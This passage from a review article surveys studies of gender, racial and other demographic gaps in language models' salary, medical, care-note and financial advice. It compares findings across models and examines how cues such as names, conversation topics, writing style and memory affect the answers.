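In total, the models ranked ten items significantly higher for women and fourteen higher for men. These 24 differences depend on one another, because an item can rise in a ranking only if others fall. When a model moves remote work from tenth place to fifth, for example, it pushes five other items down. Some items may therefore rank higher for men only because flexible work pushed them down in the women's lists. Wellness programmes were the only item without a significant difference, whereas in Study 1, mentions of mental health support and wellness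 programmes had gone mostly to women.

The researchers then tested whether the differences followed a familiar stereotype. They asked 500 American adults, recruited online, to rate each item from −10 (strongly associated with the traditional breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with the traditional caregiver). They compared these ratings with how much more important the models had made each item for men than for women. The more people associated an item with caregiving, the less the models tended to emphasise it for men than for women. The correlation was −0.71, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings and 0 no relationship. With only 25 items, the estimate is imprecise (confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45), but even −0.45 is a substantial relationship. The pattern appeared in all four models.

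The prompts included nothing about children or what the candidate wanted, so the models could base their advice about flexible hours and parental leave only on gender. These benefits are valuable, and many women would be glad of a reminder to ask for them. Born and colleagues discuss the objection that the models are just predicting what women tend to prefer. Whether that objection holds depends on where the differences come from.

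This kind of difference is also harder to notice than a lower salary figure. A woman can compare a salary with published pay data, and more employers now have to disclose pay ranges, but she has no similar reference for whether equity belongs near the top of her list. If she never asks for equity, the employer may never offer it, and nobody will record that she missed out.

### A study that found higher figures for women

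Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) reached a different result in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. Each of their 100 salary questions describes a job offer in detail, such as a marketing manager's post at a mid-sized online retailer in Austin, Texas, for someone with a marketing degree and five years of experience. The user asks what starting salary to request. The only sign of the user's gender or race is a real person's earlier conversation with a chatbot, which the researchers placed before the question.

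In tests of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, and Qwen3 recommended higher salaries to non-binary users than to men. The models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications. They also recommended lower salaries to older users.

All these gaps were small. The largest averaged just over $400, less than 1% of any salary above $40,000. The researchers turned off random word choice and collected one answer for each pairing of conversation and question. If the models answered in round numbers, as ChatGPT did for Geiger and colleagues, a $400 average could mean that 8% of one group got a figure $5,000 higher than the other group did, and the rest got the same figure as the other group.

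Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, put the same salary questions to seven models, including GPT-4o Mini and two versions of Llama 3.1. They signalled gender through outright statements, names and earlier conversations, using two forms of each. The models' average salary figures for women were lower than those for men by $772 and $835 with outright statements, $56 and $243 with names, and $43 and $29 with earlier conversations. None of these differences was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against a gap because the test averaged over very different jobs, whose salaries vary by far more than $800.

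| Study | Sign of gender | Models | Average difference | Who got more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues, employee's prompts | Stated pronouns | Four ChatGPT versions, 2023–2024 | $783 to $1,324 | Men, in all four |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | Stated sex | Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 Plus | Not published; 12 of 40 tests significant | Men, by the researchers' description |
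| Kearney and colleagues | Earlier conversation | Llama 3 70B, Qwen3 32B | At most just over $400 | Women, in Llama 3 |
| Weeber and colleagues | Six different cues | Seven models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o Mini | $29 to $835 | Men, but not significantly |
| Born and colleagues, Study 1 | Stated gender | Open-ended requests, 6,000 queries | $2,408 | Men |
| Born and colleagues, Study 2 | First name and pronouns | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | $1,594 to $15,915 | Men, in all four |

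### Why the results differ

The results of Weeber and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement comes from how a model learns the user's gender. When they kept the questions the same but replaced an outright statement of gender with an earlier conversation, the gap shrank from about $800 to less than $50. Kearney and colleagues used only earlier conversations, so they probably gave their models a weak signal of gender. Other features of a conversation, such as its topic and the user's writing style, could also raise or lower a salary figure by a few hundred dollars.

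But the cue can't be the whole explanation. In Study 2, Born and colleagues used only names and pronouns, yet Claude's gap was more than six times the gap they found with stated gender in Study 1. The model also matters, because Claude and Llama received the same prompts and their gaps differed by a factor of ten. It may be relevant that Kearney and colleagues found their exception in a Llama model and that a later Llama had the smallest gap in Study 2. In the test by Sorokovikova and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller relative of Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the two models that most often gave women and men different figures.

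Another possible reason is that gender has less influence on the figure when the prompt gives details such as the candidate's degree, experience and employer. Geiger and colleagues and Kearney and colleagues gave such details and found small gaps. An older experiment, in which models acted as hiring managers, also found a smaller gap when the prompt included more detail. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 3 either just a candidate's name and the job or a full biography as well. In occupations with a significant gender gap, the average size of the gap was 3.75% without the biography and 1.17% with it. Claude is again an exception, because the candidates in Study 2 had fixed qualifications and experience and the gap was still nearly $16,000.

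The dollar gap depends partly on how well the job pays. A gap of 1% is $1,000 on a salary of $100,000 and $2,000 on one of $200,000, so a study of managers and consultants will tend to find larger dollar gaps than one of new graduates, even if the percentage gap between men and women is the same in both. Percentages would make the studies easier to compare, but most of them report dollars.

A model that gives unequal advice may show no gap on a related task. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) had four models invent typical workers in 41 occupations, including their salaries. The median difference between the invented men and women in the same occupation was $0, compared with about $7,000 in men's favor in official US data. The four models were not the ones in Study 2, so the contrast with that study is only suggestive. But a developer who checked for bias by asking a model what typical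 women and men earn could easily miss a gap in the advice it gives.

The studies support the claim that chatbots tend to recommend lower salaries to women who state or clearly signal their gender. Geiger and colleagues and Born and colleagues tested eight model versions between them, and all eight recommended higher salaries to men when gender was clear and the advice was for the candidate. The evidence for the opposite pattern is a gap of a few hundred dollars in a single model that was given a faint cue to gender. The typical size of the gap is much less certain, and a figure from one model is a poor guide to the gap in another.

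### What nobody has tested yet

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments by Born and colleagues, which came out only in October 2026. In the closest newer study, from November 2026, Keita and colleagues tested models that estimate a candidate's salary from a résumé, as a recruiter might. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions of the same résumés.

Study 2 also used only stereotypically White names. Born and colleagues did this to keep the experiment simple, since earlier audits had suggested that race could also change the advice. The results don't show what a Black or Hispanic woman would be told to ask for, and the gap for her could be considerably larger. Nghiem and colleagues found differences of up to 1.8% between men and women with the same biographies, but up to 5% between groups defined by both race and gender. Study 2 also didn't include non-binary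 users. Geiger and colleagues, like Kearney and colleagues, sometimes found higher figures for them than for men.

All these experiments use identical questions for women and men, but real women and men ask somewhat different ones. OpenAI found that among people who ask ChatGPT about pay, those with typically feminine names ask somewhat more often for help converting or calculating pay, and those with typically masculine names ask somewhat more often about a role at a particular company. Such differences can affect the answers. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), a study of investment advice from GPT-5.2, attributes two-thirds of the gender difference in recommended shareholdings to men and women writing different prompts, and one-third to the gender label itself. If salary advice works similarly, the gap between the advice real women and men receive could be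 larger than these experiments indicate, or smaller if women tend to ask in ways that produce higher figures.

The most important gap in the evidence is that no one has shown what users do with the advice. In a survey of 1,000 employees by the pay-software company Payscale, 18% said they got salary information from AI assistants (DeRose, 2025, *Even AI tools like ChatGPT think your employees should be making more*). Born and colleagues cite decades of research in which people's expectations before a negotiation influenced how they bargained and what they got. A lower suggestion could therefore plausibly lead to a lower salary.

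If a woman accepts a starting salary $2,408 below a man's, the gap in Study 1, and both then get raises of 3% a year, she earns about $27,600 less over ten years. But this assumes that the full difference in advice carries over into pay. She may ignore the chatbot or check its figure elsewhere, and the employer may have a fixed pay band that leads to the same offer whatever she asks for.

The advice could even help women while remaining biased. If a woman without advice would ask for $10,000 less than a similar man, and a chatbot reduces the difference to $2,408, she is better off using it, but the advice it gives men would help her more. Researchers could test this by randomly giving job seekers the advice a model writes for a woman, the advice it writes for a man, or no advice, then recording what they ask for and what they are paid.

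## Can users be treated differently without stating who they are?

Few people mention their gender or race before they ask a chatbot for advice, but the chatbot may have signs of both. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and Eloundou and colleagues showed that a name alone can change which answer is more likely. Its memory can also include facts from earlier conversations, such as a pregnancy or a job in nursing. The wording of the request can be a sign too. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) cites meta-analyses that found robust differences between women's and men's language, though these vary with the context. Hofmann and colleagues found that models recommended harsher hypothetical sentences for defendants who wrote in African American English.

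### Real conversations in front of fixed questions

Kearney and colleagues, whose salary results differed from most others, wanted to test the effect of the clues to identity that people leave when they write naturally. They used PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. The participants had reported their gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. Some talked about whatever they liked, while others were asked to discuss their values or something controversial. The conversations were short, averaging 3.4 turns.

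The researchers added each of 534 fixed questions to the end of every conversation, as if the user had asked it next. This produced about 4.3 million prompts for each of the two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Of the questions, 100 were about salary, 102 about whether to seek medical care, 100 about legal rights, 100 about eligibility for US government benefits and 132 about politically charged facts, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. A doctor checked that the right answer to each medical question was the same for everyone. All but the salary questions required a yes or no, and for these the researchers recorded the probability that the model would answer "Yes".

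They then calculated two scores. Sensitivity is the percentage of questions on which a model's responses to two groups differ significantly. Bias measures whether the responses shift in the same direction across all the questions in a field. Suppose women get higher figures than men on 30 of 100 salary questions, lower figures on another 30, and the same figures on the rest. If the gaps are equally large, sensitivity to gender is 60% but bias is zero. Women's figures are then no lower than men's on average, but an individual woman may still get worse advice because of her gender.

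In some fields, responses to women differed from responses to men on more than half of the questions, and responses to Black users differed from responses to White users just as often. Chance alone would produce differences on about 5%. For non-binary users, the figure was around 10–20%, but PRISM includes so few of them that real differences would be hard to detect.

These percentages can exaggerate what users would notice. With thousands of conversations per question, a small shift in the probability of "Yes" can be statistically significant even if nearly everyone gets the same answer. The researchers also chose the versions of the medical and legal questions that each model was most uncertain about, where a slight influence has the most effect.

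The bias scores show which groups gained or lost overall. The table compares women and non-binary users with men, and users from other ethnic groups with White users.

| Field | By gender | By ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Higher for women (Llama 3) and for non-binary users (Qwen3) | Lower for non-White users, including those of mixed ethnicity |
| Advice to seek medical care | Less often for non-binary users (Qwen3) | More often for most non-White users, less often for those of mixed ethnicity |
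| Legal answers in the user's favour | More often for women and non-binary users (Llama 3) | More often for Black users, less often for those of mixed ethnicity (Qwen3) |
| Eligibility for benefits | Less often for women and non-binary users (both models) | Less consistent than the differences by gender |
| Politically liberal answers | More often for women and non-binary users (both models) | More often for Hispanic users, less often for Black users (both models) |

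No group did better or worse in every field. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women and gave them more favourable legal answers, but told them less often that they qualified for benefits. The two models tended to favour the same groups in medicine and politics but opposite groups in law. A single stereotype of women shared by both models would not easily explain this pattern.

The ethnic comparisons are weak evidence about how the models treat Black Americans. Most of the Black participants in PRISM came from Africa, and the researchers did not adjust for region when they compared ethnic groups. A gap between Black and White users may therefore be partly a gap between people in different parts of the world, who write different varieties of English and have different concerns.

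### Style or topic?

Women in PRISM were also more likely to discuss recipes, travel and LGBTQ+ identity, while men were more likely to discuss sport, music and machine learning. A difference in the answers women and men received could therefore come from these topics rather than from the way they write.

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues tested this by largely repeating the experiment with newer and smaller models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B). They used 50 questions from each field and added a second set of 26,521 conversations from India and the United States. They recorded the models' answers instead of the probability of "Yes".

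The gaps between groups were again small. Where salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged about $360 and was at most $571. These groups were often defined by region or religion. Gaps between genders in PRISM were on the order of $100. On yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was about 2.5 answers out of 50. Sensitivity can be high even when gaps are small, because it measures how many answers change, regardless of the size of each change.

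Individual conversations had much larger effects. Two conversation histories could lead to recommended salaries up to $20,000 apart for the same job. The models recommended higher salaries after a conversation about luxury travel and lower ones after a conversation about a tight budget or a job search. In the larger set of conversations, a statistical model that included the topic, the writing style and the user's demographics accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary figures, and topics were the strongest predictors.

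To compare topic and group directly, the researchers looked at pairs of PRISM users and calculated how far apart Gemma's salary recommendations were on average:

| | Same demographic group | Different demographic group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,678 | $1,681 |

The distance increases by about $180 when the topics differ and by $3 to $14 when the groups differ. Most of it remains even when topic and group are the same. PRISM's topics are broad, so two conversations about travel may still have little in common. Other details of a conversation presumably matter too.

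Topic therefore explains why two people get different advice much better than demographic group does, but it explains only part of the small gap between groups. Adding topic to the researchers' statistical models typically reduced the influence of demographics by only about 14%. Topic's full contribution may be larger, because the models already included many measures of style and vocabulary, some of which also reflect topic.

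A gap in salary advice that comes from conversation topics can still be unfair, because the subject of an earlier chat has no bearing on what a job should pay. Younger users in PRISM talked more about searching for a job, and such conversations led to lower salary recommendations. A young applicant can therefore get a lower figure without the model inferring their age.

### Hedging and workplace emails

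Researchers can separate style from topic by changing only the wording of a request. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) used GPT-4 to rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. One version of each request contained features that linguists have found more often in women's language: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), words such as "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other version was direct and had few of these features.

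The researchers sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model. Replies to the version with more features of women's language generally used simpler words and were easier to read, and GPT-4's were also less formal. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications. The 27 resignation letters were too few to show much.

The differences were modest. On a standard scale of reading difficulty, GPT-4's job applications scored at a school grade of about 13.3 for the version with women's features and 13.7 for the direct version. Its emails scored about 9.6 and 9.9, respectively. A slightly simpler email may even be better, since colleagues have to read it.

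Dunham (2026) reported in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, an article for the magazine Human Resources Director, that Van Koevering said an AI judge had preferred the documents from the male version "most of the time". The published counts show a weaker preference. GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of documents and judged the direct version's author more competent in 25, the other author more competent in 11, and the two equal in 67. The direct version did not win a majority of the pairs on competence, intelligence, seniority or power, the four qualities tested.

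The models are unlikely to have produced the whole effect just by copying the tone of the request. Van Koevering and Field found that the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply. But a model can also respond to what the wording asks for. In the researchers' example, one request tells the model to "compose an email" and the other begins "Let's compose an email together". The second reply opens with an offer to help and a suggestion to start with a basic structure. If the researchers scored the whole reply, as they appear to have done, such an opening would lower the reply's formality score even if the email itself was just as formal.

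The rewritten requests also exaggerate how women write. One asks for help with a visa letter "if it's not too much trouble" and then for a second version "if it's okay with you". Human raters judged the requests with women's features less realistic than the direct ones, with average scores of 3.35 and 4.33 on a five-point scale. In a large collection of real chatbot requests, only about 5% of those written in full sentences contained a hedge, and fewer than 1% contained a tag question. The experiment is good evidence that models respond to this style, but it doesn't show how much simpler the average woman's emails become.

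Giving the model a woman's or a man's name to sign the document with had almost no effect, so for writing tasks like these, an audit that changed only the name would have missed the difference. A man who hedges would presumably also get the simpler email.

### What a model's internal activity reveals

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict something about the user from these numbers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to look for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a version of Llama 2. The probes were accurate, but they were trained on conversations written by a language model, which had been instructed to reflect the user's characteristics and probably relied on stereotypes to do so.

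A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about the user's gender. But the activations are computed from the text, so the probe may only be detecting gender cues that were already there. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that some of their claims held up while the text itself largely explained others. A high probe score alone therefore can't establish that a model has formed a representation of the user.

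Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, controlled the text more carefully. They wrote templates in which a user asks about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, then filled them with either neutral or stereotyped items. In Gemma 2, the probe labelled users as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items and 7.4% of those with neutral items. Even after users stated their gender, the probe assigned the wrong one in up to 38.6% of Llama 3.1 conversations about interests associated with another gender. When the researchers asked the models directly for an unstated characteristic, the answers almost never named the stereotyped group, so asking a chatbot doesn't reveal what it has inferred about a user.

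Real conversations contain fewer clues. In their 2026 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues had a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, guess the user's gender and ethnicity from each PRISM conversation. It was right about gender roughly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common gender. For ethnicity, always guessing the largest group would have been more accurate than Kimi. However, each guess relied on one short conversation, and a chatbot that remembers months of conversations has much more information about the user.

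None of this shows that a model uses the information when it answers. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, created pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with small cues to the user's race, gender or age and the other without. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. In the strongest case, the difference in activations between the two conversations correlated at 0.87 with how much the recommendations differed.

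The researchers then removed the part of the activations corresponding to one type of cue. In Mistral 7B, removing the gender signal lowered the share of films stereotypically associated with the user's gender by about 17 percentage points and left the share associated with race almost unchanged, so the signal was influencing the recommendations. But the share of targeted films fell significantly in only 7 of 18 settings, and the share in the other category stayed the same in only 3 of those.

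Even this does not prove that the model infers that the user is a woman and then chooses films for women. The cues mention things such as a hobby or a holiday, and the model may recommend films related to those. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations. They also tested only fairly small models, mainly on films. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) covers career recommendations, which are closer to pay. It reports that demographics inferred from indirect cues influence these recommendations, even though commercial models refuse to answer when a user asks which careers are open to her "as a woman".

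A model can also treat groups differently without identifying them. Tonneau and colleagues asked each of their models to guess the user's race from the experiment's prompts. The smallest, OLMo 2 7B, never guessed that a user who wrote in African American English was Black. Yet the gap between its answers to those users and its answers to users who wrote in standard English was larger than any other model's. Preventing the model from guessing race would not have removed that gap.

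### Does memory widen the gap?

When a chatbot has memory, a clue to the user's identity that appeared once can become part of every later request. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes a general process in which the system stores information about the user, selects or transforms what seems useful for the current request, and generates an answer with that information in its context. The user doesn't see the selection. For a question about salary, the system might select the user's job and city, which are relevant, along with a first name or a mention of maternity leave, which shouldn't affect the figure.

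*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that personal details from different conversations can together reveal things people don't expect. Someone who has never stated her gender may have mentioned a husband in one chat and a prenatal appointment in another.

Tonneau and colleagues came close to testing such a system when they put notes in the style of ChatGPT's memory before their questions. Notes that gave only a first name usually led to nearly equal results for Black and White users. Notes that stated the user's race often led to a gap, although its direction varied. This is probably because names are a weak signal of race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users as Black in 99% of cases when the note stated their race, but in only 9–36% when it gave a name, depending on the list of names. Its salary recommendations differed by an average of $1,239 when users were grouped by the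 race it guessed, but by only $238, which was not significant, when they were grouped by the race the researchers had signalled.

This suggests that what a chatbot remembers matters more than whether it has a memory. A saved line such as "User is a woman" would probably affect advice more than a saved name or an old chat about recipes. The salary test by Weeber and colleagues gave similar results, except for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which showed a large gap in response to names and pronouns.

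Memory could also narrow a gap. If a chatbot has stored a user's degree, experience and current pay, its answers may depend less on what it associates with her gender. The model tested by Nghiem and colleagues showed a smaller gap when it was given a full biography.

All these experiments imitated memory through an API by placing one note or one conversation before a question. A real system selects from many stored details and may leave out the user's gender. The test in which 800 people asked questions through their own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts involved real personalisation, but the researchers did not compare women with men.

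Measurements show that a note about a user's identity can change a chatbot's next answer. Some people also predict that memory will make bias permanent, but that has not been measured. If the same note precedes every salary question and the model responds to it each time, a woman could get lower figures for years. The gap would not grow, though, unless the chatbot stored its own low recommendation, perhaps as the user's "target salary", and used it as the starting point for the next one.

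This could happen, but the experiments described here each measured a single answer rather than following an account over time. The forecast also assumes that the model stays the same. Companies replace their models often, and the gap a saved note produces may shrink, grow or reverse with the next version. Users can also delete a saved detail or switch memory off, although their wording and the current topic would still affect the answer.

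## Does medical and financial advice change with gender and race?

Language models learn medicine partly from text written by doctors, and doctors have not treated everyone's pain alike. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an emergency-department study in which women and men had similar pain scores, but 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. In another study, half of the White medical students and trainee doctors believed false claims about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower than the rest did. The paper, an audit from November 2026, tested whether language models reproduce these disparities.

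### Pain ratings and opioid offers

The researchers gave each model a short case, such as a kidney stone or a broken thigh bone, and told it to answer as a physician, rating the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and choosing a type of painkiller. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own rating, and the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. The researchers therefore replaced the rating with a description of behaviour, such as pacing the room.

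Every case came in eight versions, one for each combination of four races (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and two sexes, with all other text unchanged. Some prompts stated race and sex ("a 38-year-old Black woman"), and others gave only a name, such as Lakisha Washington. Developers train models to respond carefully to stated race, so a disparity might appear only when the prompt gives just a name.

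The researchers began with four small models and six cases, then extended the test to 17 models, some of them in several configurations, and added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a 2021 dataset written by a clinician. In the Q-Pain cases, the model decides whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high. The table shows the Q-Pain results for one model from each of six families. The first three columns of figures describe the answers for a White man whose race and sex were stated. The last two show the largest gap between White men and any other group, first with stated labels and then with names. A plus sign means the other group got a higher rating or more opioid offers.

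| Model | Pain rating | Opioid offered | High dose | Largest gap in rating (label / name) | Largest gap in opioid offers, in percentage points (label / name) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.59 | 97% | 26% | +0.05 / +0.07 | −2.0 / +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.61 | 91% | 33% | −0.07 / +0.05 | +2.0 / −5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.30 | 95% | 50% | −0.09 / −0.09 | +1.3 / −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.80 | 100% | 34% | −0.03 / +0.06 | 0 / 0 |
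| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 7.59 | 97% | 11% | +0.15 / +0.14 | −1.3 / −3.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7.76 | 100% | 36% | +0.09 / −0.10 | −0.7 / −0.7 |

None of the 1,386 comparisons in the extended test remained significant after correction for their total number. Six passed a less demanding correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients whose race was stated. One of the six, DeepSeek's higher pain rating for Black men, is in the table. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek also offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men.

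The evidence that pain ratings differ little between groups is strong. The largest gap on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points, and a change of about two points is needed to matter clinically. The evidence on opioids is weaker. When patients were identified only by name, the data for Gemini could not rule out a gap of more than ten percentage points for three of the seven groups. Q-Pain's reference answer is also a low dose of an opioid in all 50 cases. Human bias probably affects decisions most in doubtful cases, where a doctor could reasonably refuse an opioid, and Q-Pain contains no such cases.

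### Did names reveal a hidden disparity?

None of the four small models showed the pattern the researchers were looking for, which was lower pain ratings and fewer strong opioids for patients with Black and Hispanic names. In the larger test, Black patients' pain ratings were higher than White patients' in 15 of 17 configurations when race was stated and in 12 of 17 when a name signaled it. The typical difference was only two or three hundredths of a point.

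The choice of names can distort this kind of test. Google's Gemma 3 rated pain slightly lower for White men than for every other group, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. Ratings for the other, Todd Walsh, were in line with those for the other groups. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they could have reported the effect of a single name as a racial gap.

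The researchers also measured how often a model changed its answer when they sent the same prompt again. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer more often than that, but typically by only half a percentage point. Many medical audits lack this comparison. In an earlier audit of emergency triage by the same researchers, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Some of those changes may be random, since another team found that models change 2.5% to 23.7% of their decisions when nothing in the prompt changes.

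The choice of model affected the recommendation far more than the patient's identity did. For the same White male patients, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. Gemma also recommended it about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial provider than in compressed form on the researchers' own computer.

This null result contrasts with much of the earlier literature. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 15 of 16 studies of gender bias found it. But these studies include tests of recommendation letters and image descriptions, often with much older models. They show that bias is common in models that people might use in medicine, but not that these models underrate women's pain.

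### Care notes from Gemma and Llama 3

A model can also disadvantage a patient by describing her needs less clearly to the person who decides on her care. Rickman (2025) of the London School of Economics tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using real notes that social workers had written about the needs of 617 older people from a London local authority.

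Rickman used Llama 3 to produce a male and a female version of every record and kept only pairs that matched in their number of sentences and words per sentence. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both released in 2024, then summarised each version at six different lengths, which gave 7,404 summaries per model. Rickman counted the words related to health in them:

| Terms in the summaries | Gemma, men | Gemma, women | Llama 3, men | Llama 3, women |
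|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 15,065 | 14,391 | 13,618 | 13,696 |
| Mental health | 3,623 | 3,351 | 2,912 | 2,930 |

Gemma used 4.7% more physical-health terms and 8.1% more mental-health terms for men than for women. Llama 3's counts differed by less than 1%, and Rickman found no significant gender difference in its summaries on any measure.

Gemma also used different words for men and women. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It described one man as having "a complex medical history" but, given the same record for a woman, mentioned only a medical history. In another pair of summaries, the man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, which Gemma shortened to "subsequent health complications" for the woman. Gemma was leaving out details about women rather than inventing illnesses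 for men. Rickman checked for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses across all the models' summaries.

These are the most striking examples, and most pairs differed less. The word "complex" appeared in at most 4.5% of the men's summaries and 2.8% of the women's. But local authorities allocate care according to need, so a vague summary could delay or reduce a woman's support. Rickman did not test whether care managers would decide differently after reading the two versions.

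The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 shows that developers can build a model that treats women and men alike on this task. Llama 3 may still be biased on other tasks, since a larger version recommended different salaries to women and men in the experiment by Kearney and colleagues. Later versions of Gemma may not have the same bias. Rickman's study tested an early, small version, and its successor showed no gender gap in the pain audit, although that was a different task.

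### When is a medical difference justified?

A patient's sex or race can matter when it changes the likely diagnosis or the right treatment and the doctor has no better information. Sickle cell disease, for example, is more common among Black Americans, so race may reasonably affect how soon a doctor suspects it. Once a patient's record shows the disease, race gives no reason to offer more or less pain relief. One of the cases in the pain audit was a known sickle cell patient. The researchers repeated their analysis without that case, in case the disease's association with race still influenced the models, and reached the same conclusions.

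Researchers can separate justified differences from bias by choosing cases in which the right answer is the same for everyone. Rickman removed records that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence, because changing "she" to "he" would have described a different situation. Kearney and colleagues used only medical questions with one right answer for everyone and still found small differences in how readily the models advised different groups to seek care.

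Another method is to compare a model's decisions with what later happened to real patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that Jarrett and colleagues did this for emergency triage. Mentions of homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, but mentions of race, language or insurance did not.

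A medical-sounding reason from the model is not enough to justify a difference in its advice. When researchers questioned four commercial models in 2023 about supposed racial differences in the body, all four repeated some claims that medicine has abandoned. A model that ignored sex completely might also overlook a possible pregnancy, yet it would pass an audit that excludes every case in which sex matters.

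### An assumption about wealth

Financial advice depends heavily on facts that users leave out. When Choukhmane and colleagues asked Americans to describe their finances to a chatbot, only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. The model has to fill in the missing facts, and it may do so differently for women and men.

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) makes these assumptions visible. It contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to invented Indian users who differed in gender, age, education, employment, place of residence or caste. Along with its advice, the model had to estimate each user's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following the advice.

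Before giving any advice, GPT-4o assumed that men had an average of 264,700 rupees in wealth, savings and a month's income combined. This was 60.1% more than the 165,400 rupees it assumed for women who were otherwise described identically. The comparison uses only the 1,404 of 31,734 answers without a caste or district.

The average gap is larger than the typical gap because a few very large estimates, especially for older users, raise it. The median estimate was 27,000 rupees for men and 25,000 for women, a difference of 8%. Among users with a stated job, however, the gap between the medians was 36.6%.

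Suppose a woman and a man each spend 10,000 rupees a month, and a model applies the common rule of keeping six months' expenses in reserve before investing. If it assumes that she has 25,000 rupees and he has 70,000, it will tell her to put the next 35,000 into a savings account and tell him that he can start buying shares now. The rule is sensible and the same for both, so the bias lies entirely in the assumed savings, which neither user stated. In ordinary conversation the model might never mention the amount it assumed, so the woman would have no reason to correct it.

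Mahajan's results fit this explanation. The gap between the medians grew from 8% before the advice to 20% after it, although the figures after the advice are GPT-4o's own predictions, not the results of people following it. GPT-4o more often directed men towards investing, property and starting a business, and women towards emergency funds, home-based work and basic financial education. The evidence for these differences in content is weaker than the figures, because it comes from a language model that compared the paired answers. A person who reviewed 200 of the model's judgements agreed with 97% of them, but a simple keyword count showed little difference between the advice given to men and to women.

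When Mahajan added the user's district, the average gender gap before advice fell to 2.5%. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies less on gender when the prompt includes where someone lives. But the users with a district all seem to have been young adults, while the others were as old as 70. GPT-4o's wealth estimates were low for young people of both sexes, so the gap may have shrunk because of age. The gender gap remained when Mahajan added caste, and large gaps also appeared between caste groups, with lower estimates for the castes and tribes that India officially classes as disadvantaged.

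### What American users write, and what the model adds

Newer models show a smaller gap in the same direction. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, asked 33 models from five companies for investment advice and changed only "man" to "woman" in the prompt. The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into equity funds, which invest in company shares. The gap persisted across companies and model generations. It shrank but did not disappear when the prompt gave more information about the investor.

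On a $10,000 portfolio, the difference is $180. If shares return five percentage points a year more than safer assets, the woman's money grows about 0.09 percentage points a year more slowly, and after 40 years she has roughly 3% less. She has also taken slightly less risk, which some investors would prefer.

Choukhmane and colleagues, economists at MIT Sloan and Stanford, asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and request advice in their own words, once on spending and once on investing. GPT-5.2 answered, and a smaller model converted its advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.

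The economists then simulated what would happen to people who followed such advice every year from age 22. For each simulated year, they drew a prompt written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status and inserted the simulated person's current figures. They ran the simulation once with women's prompts and once with men's, keeping pay, job losses and market returns the same.

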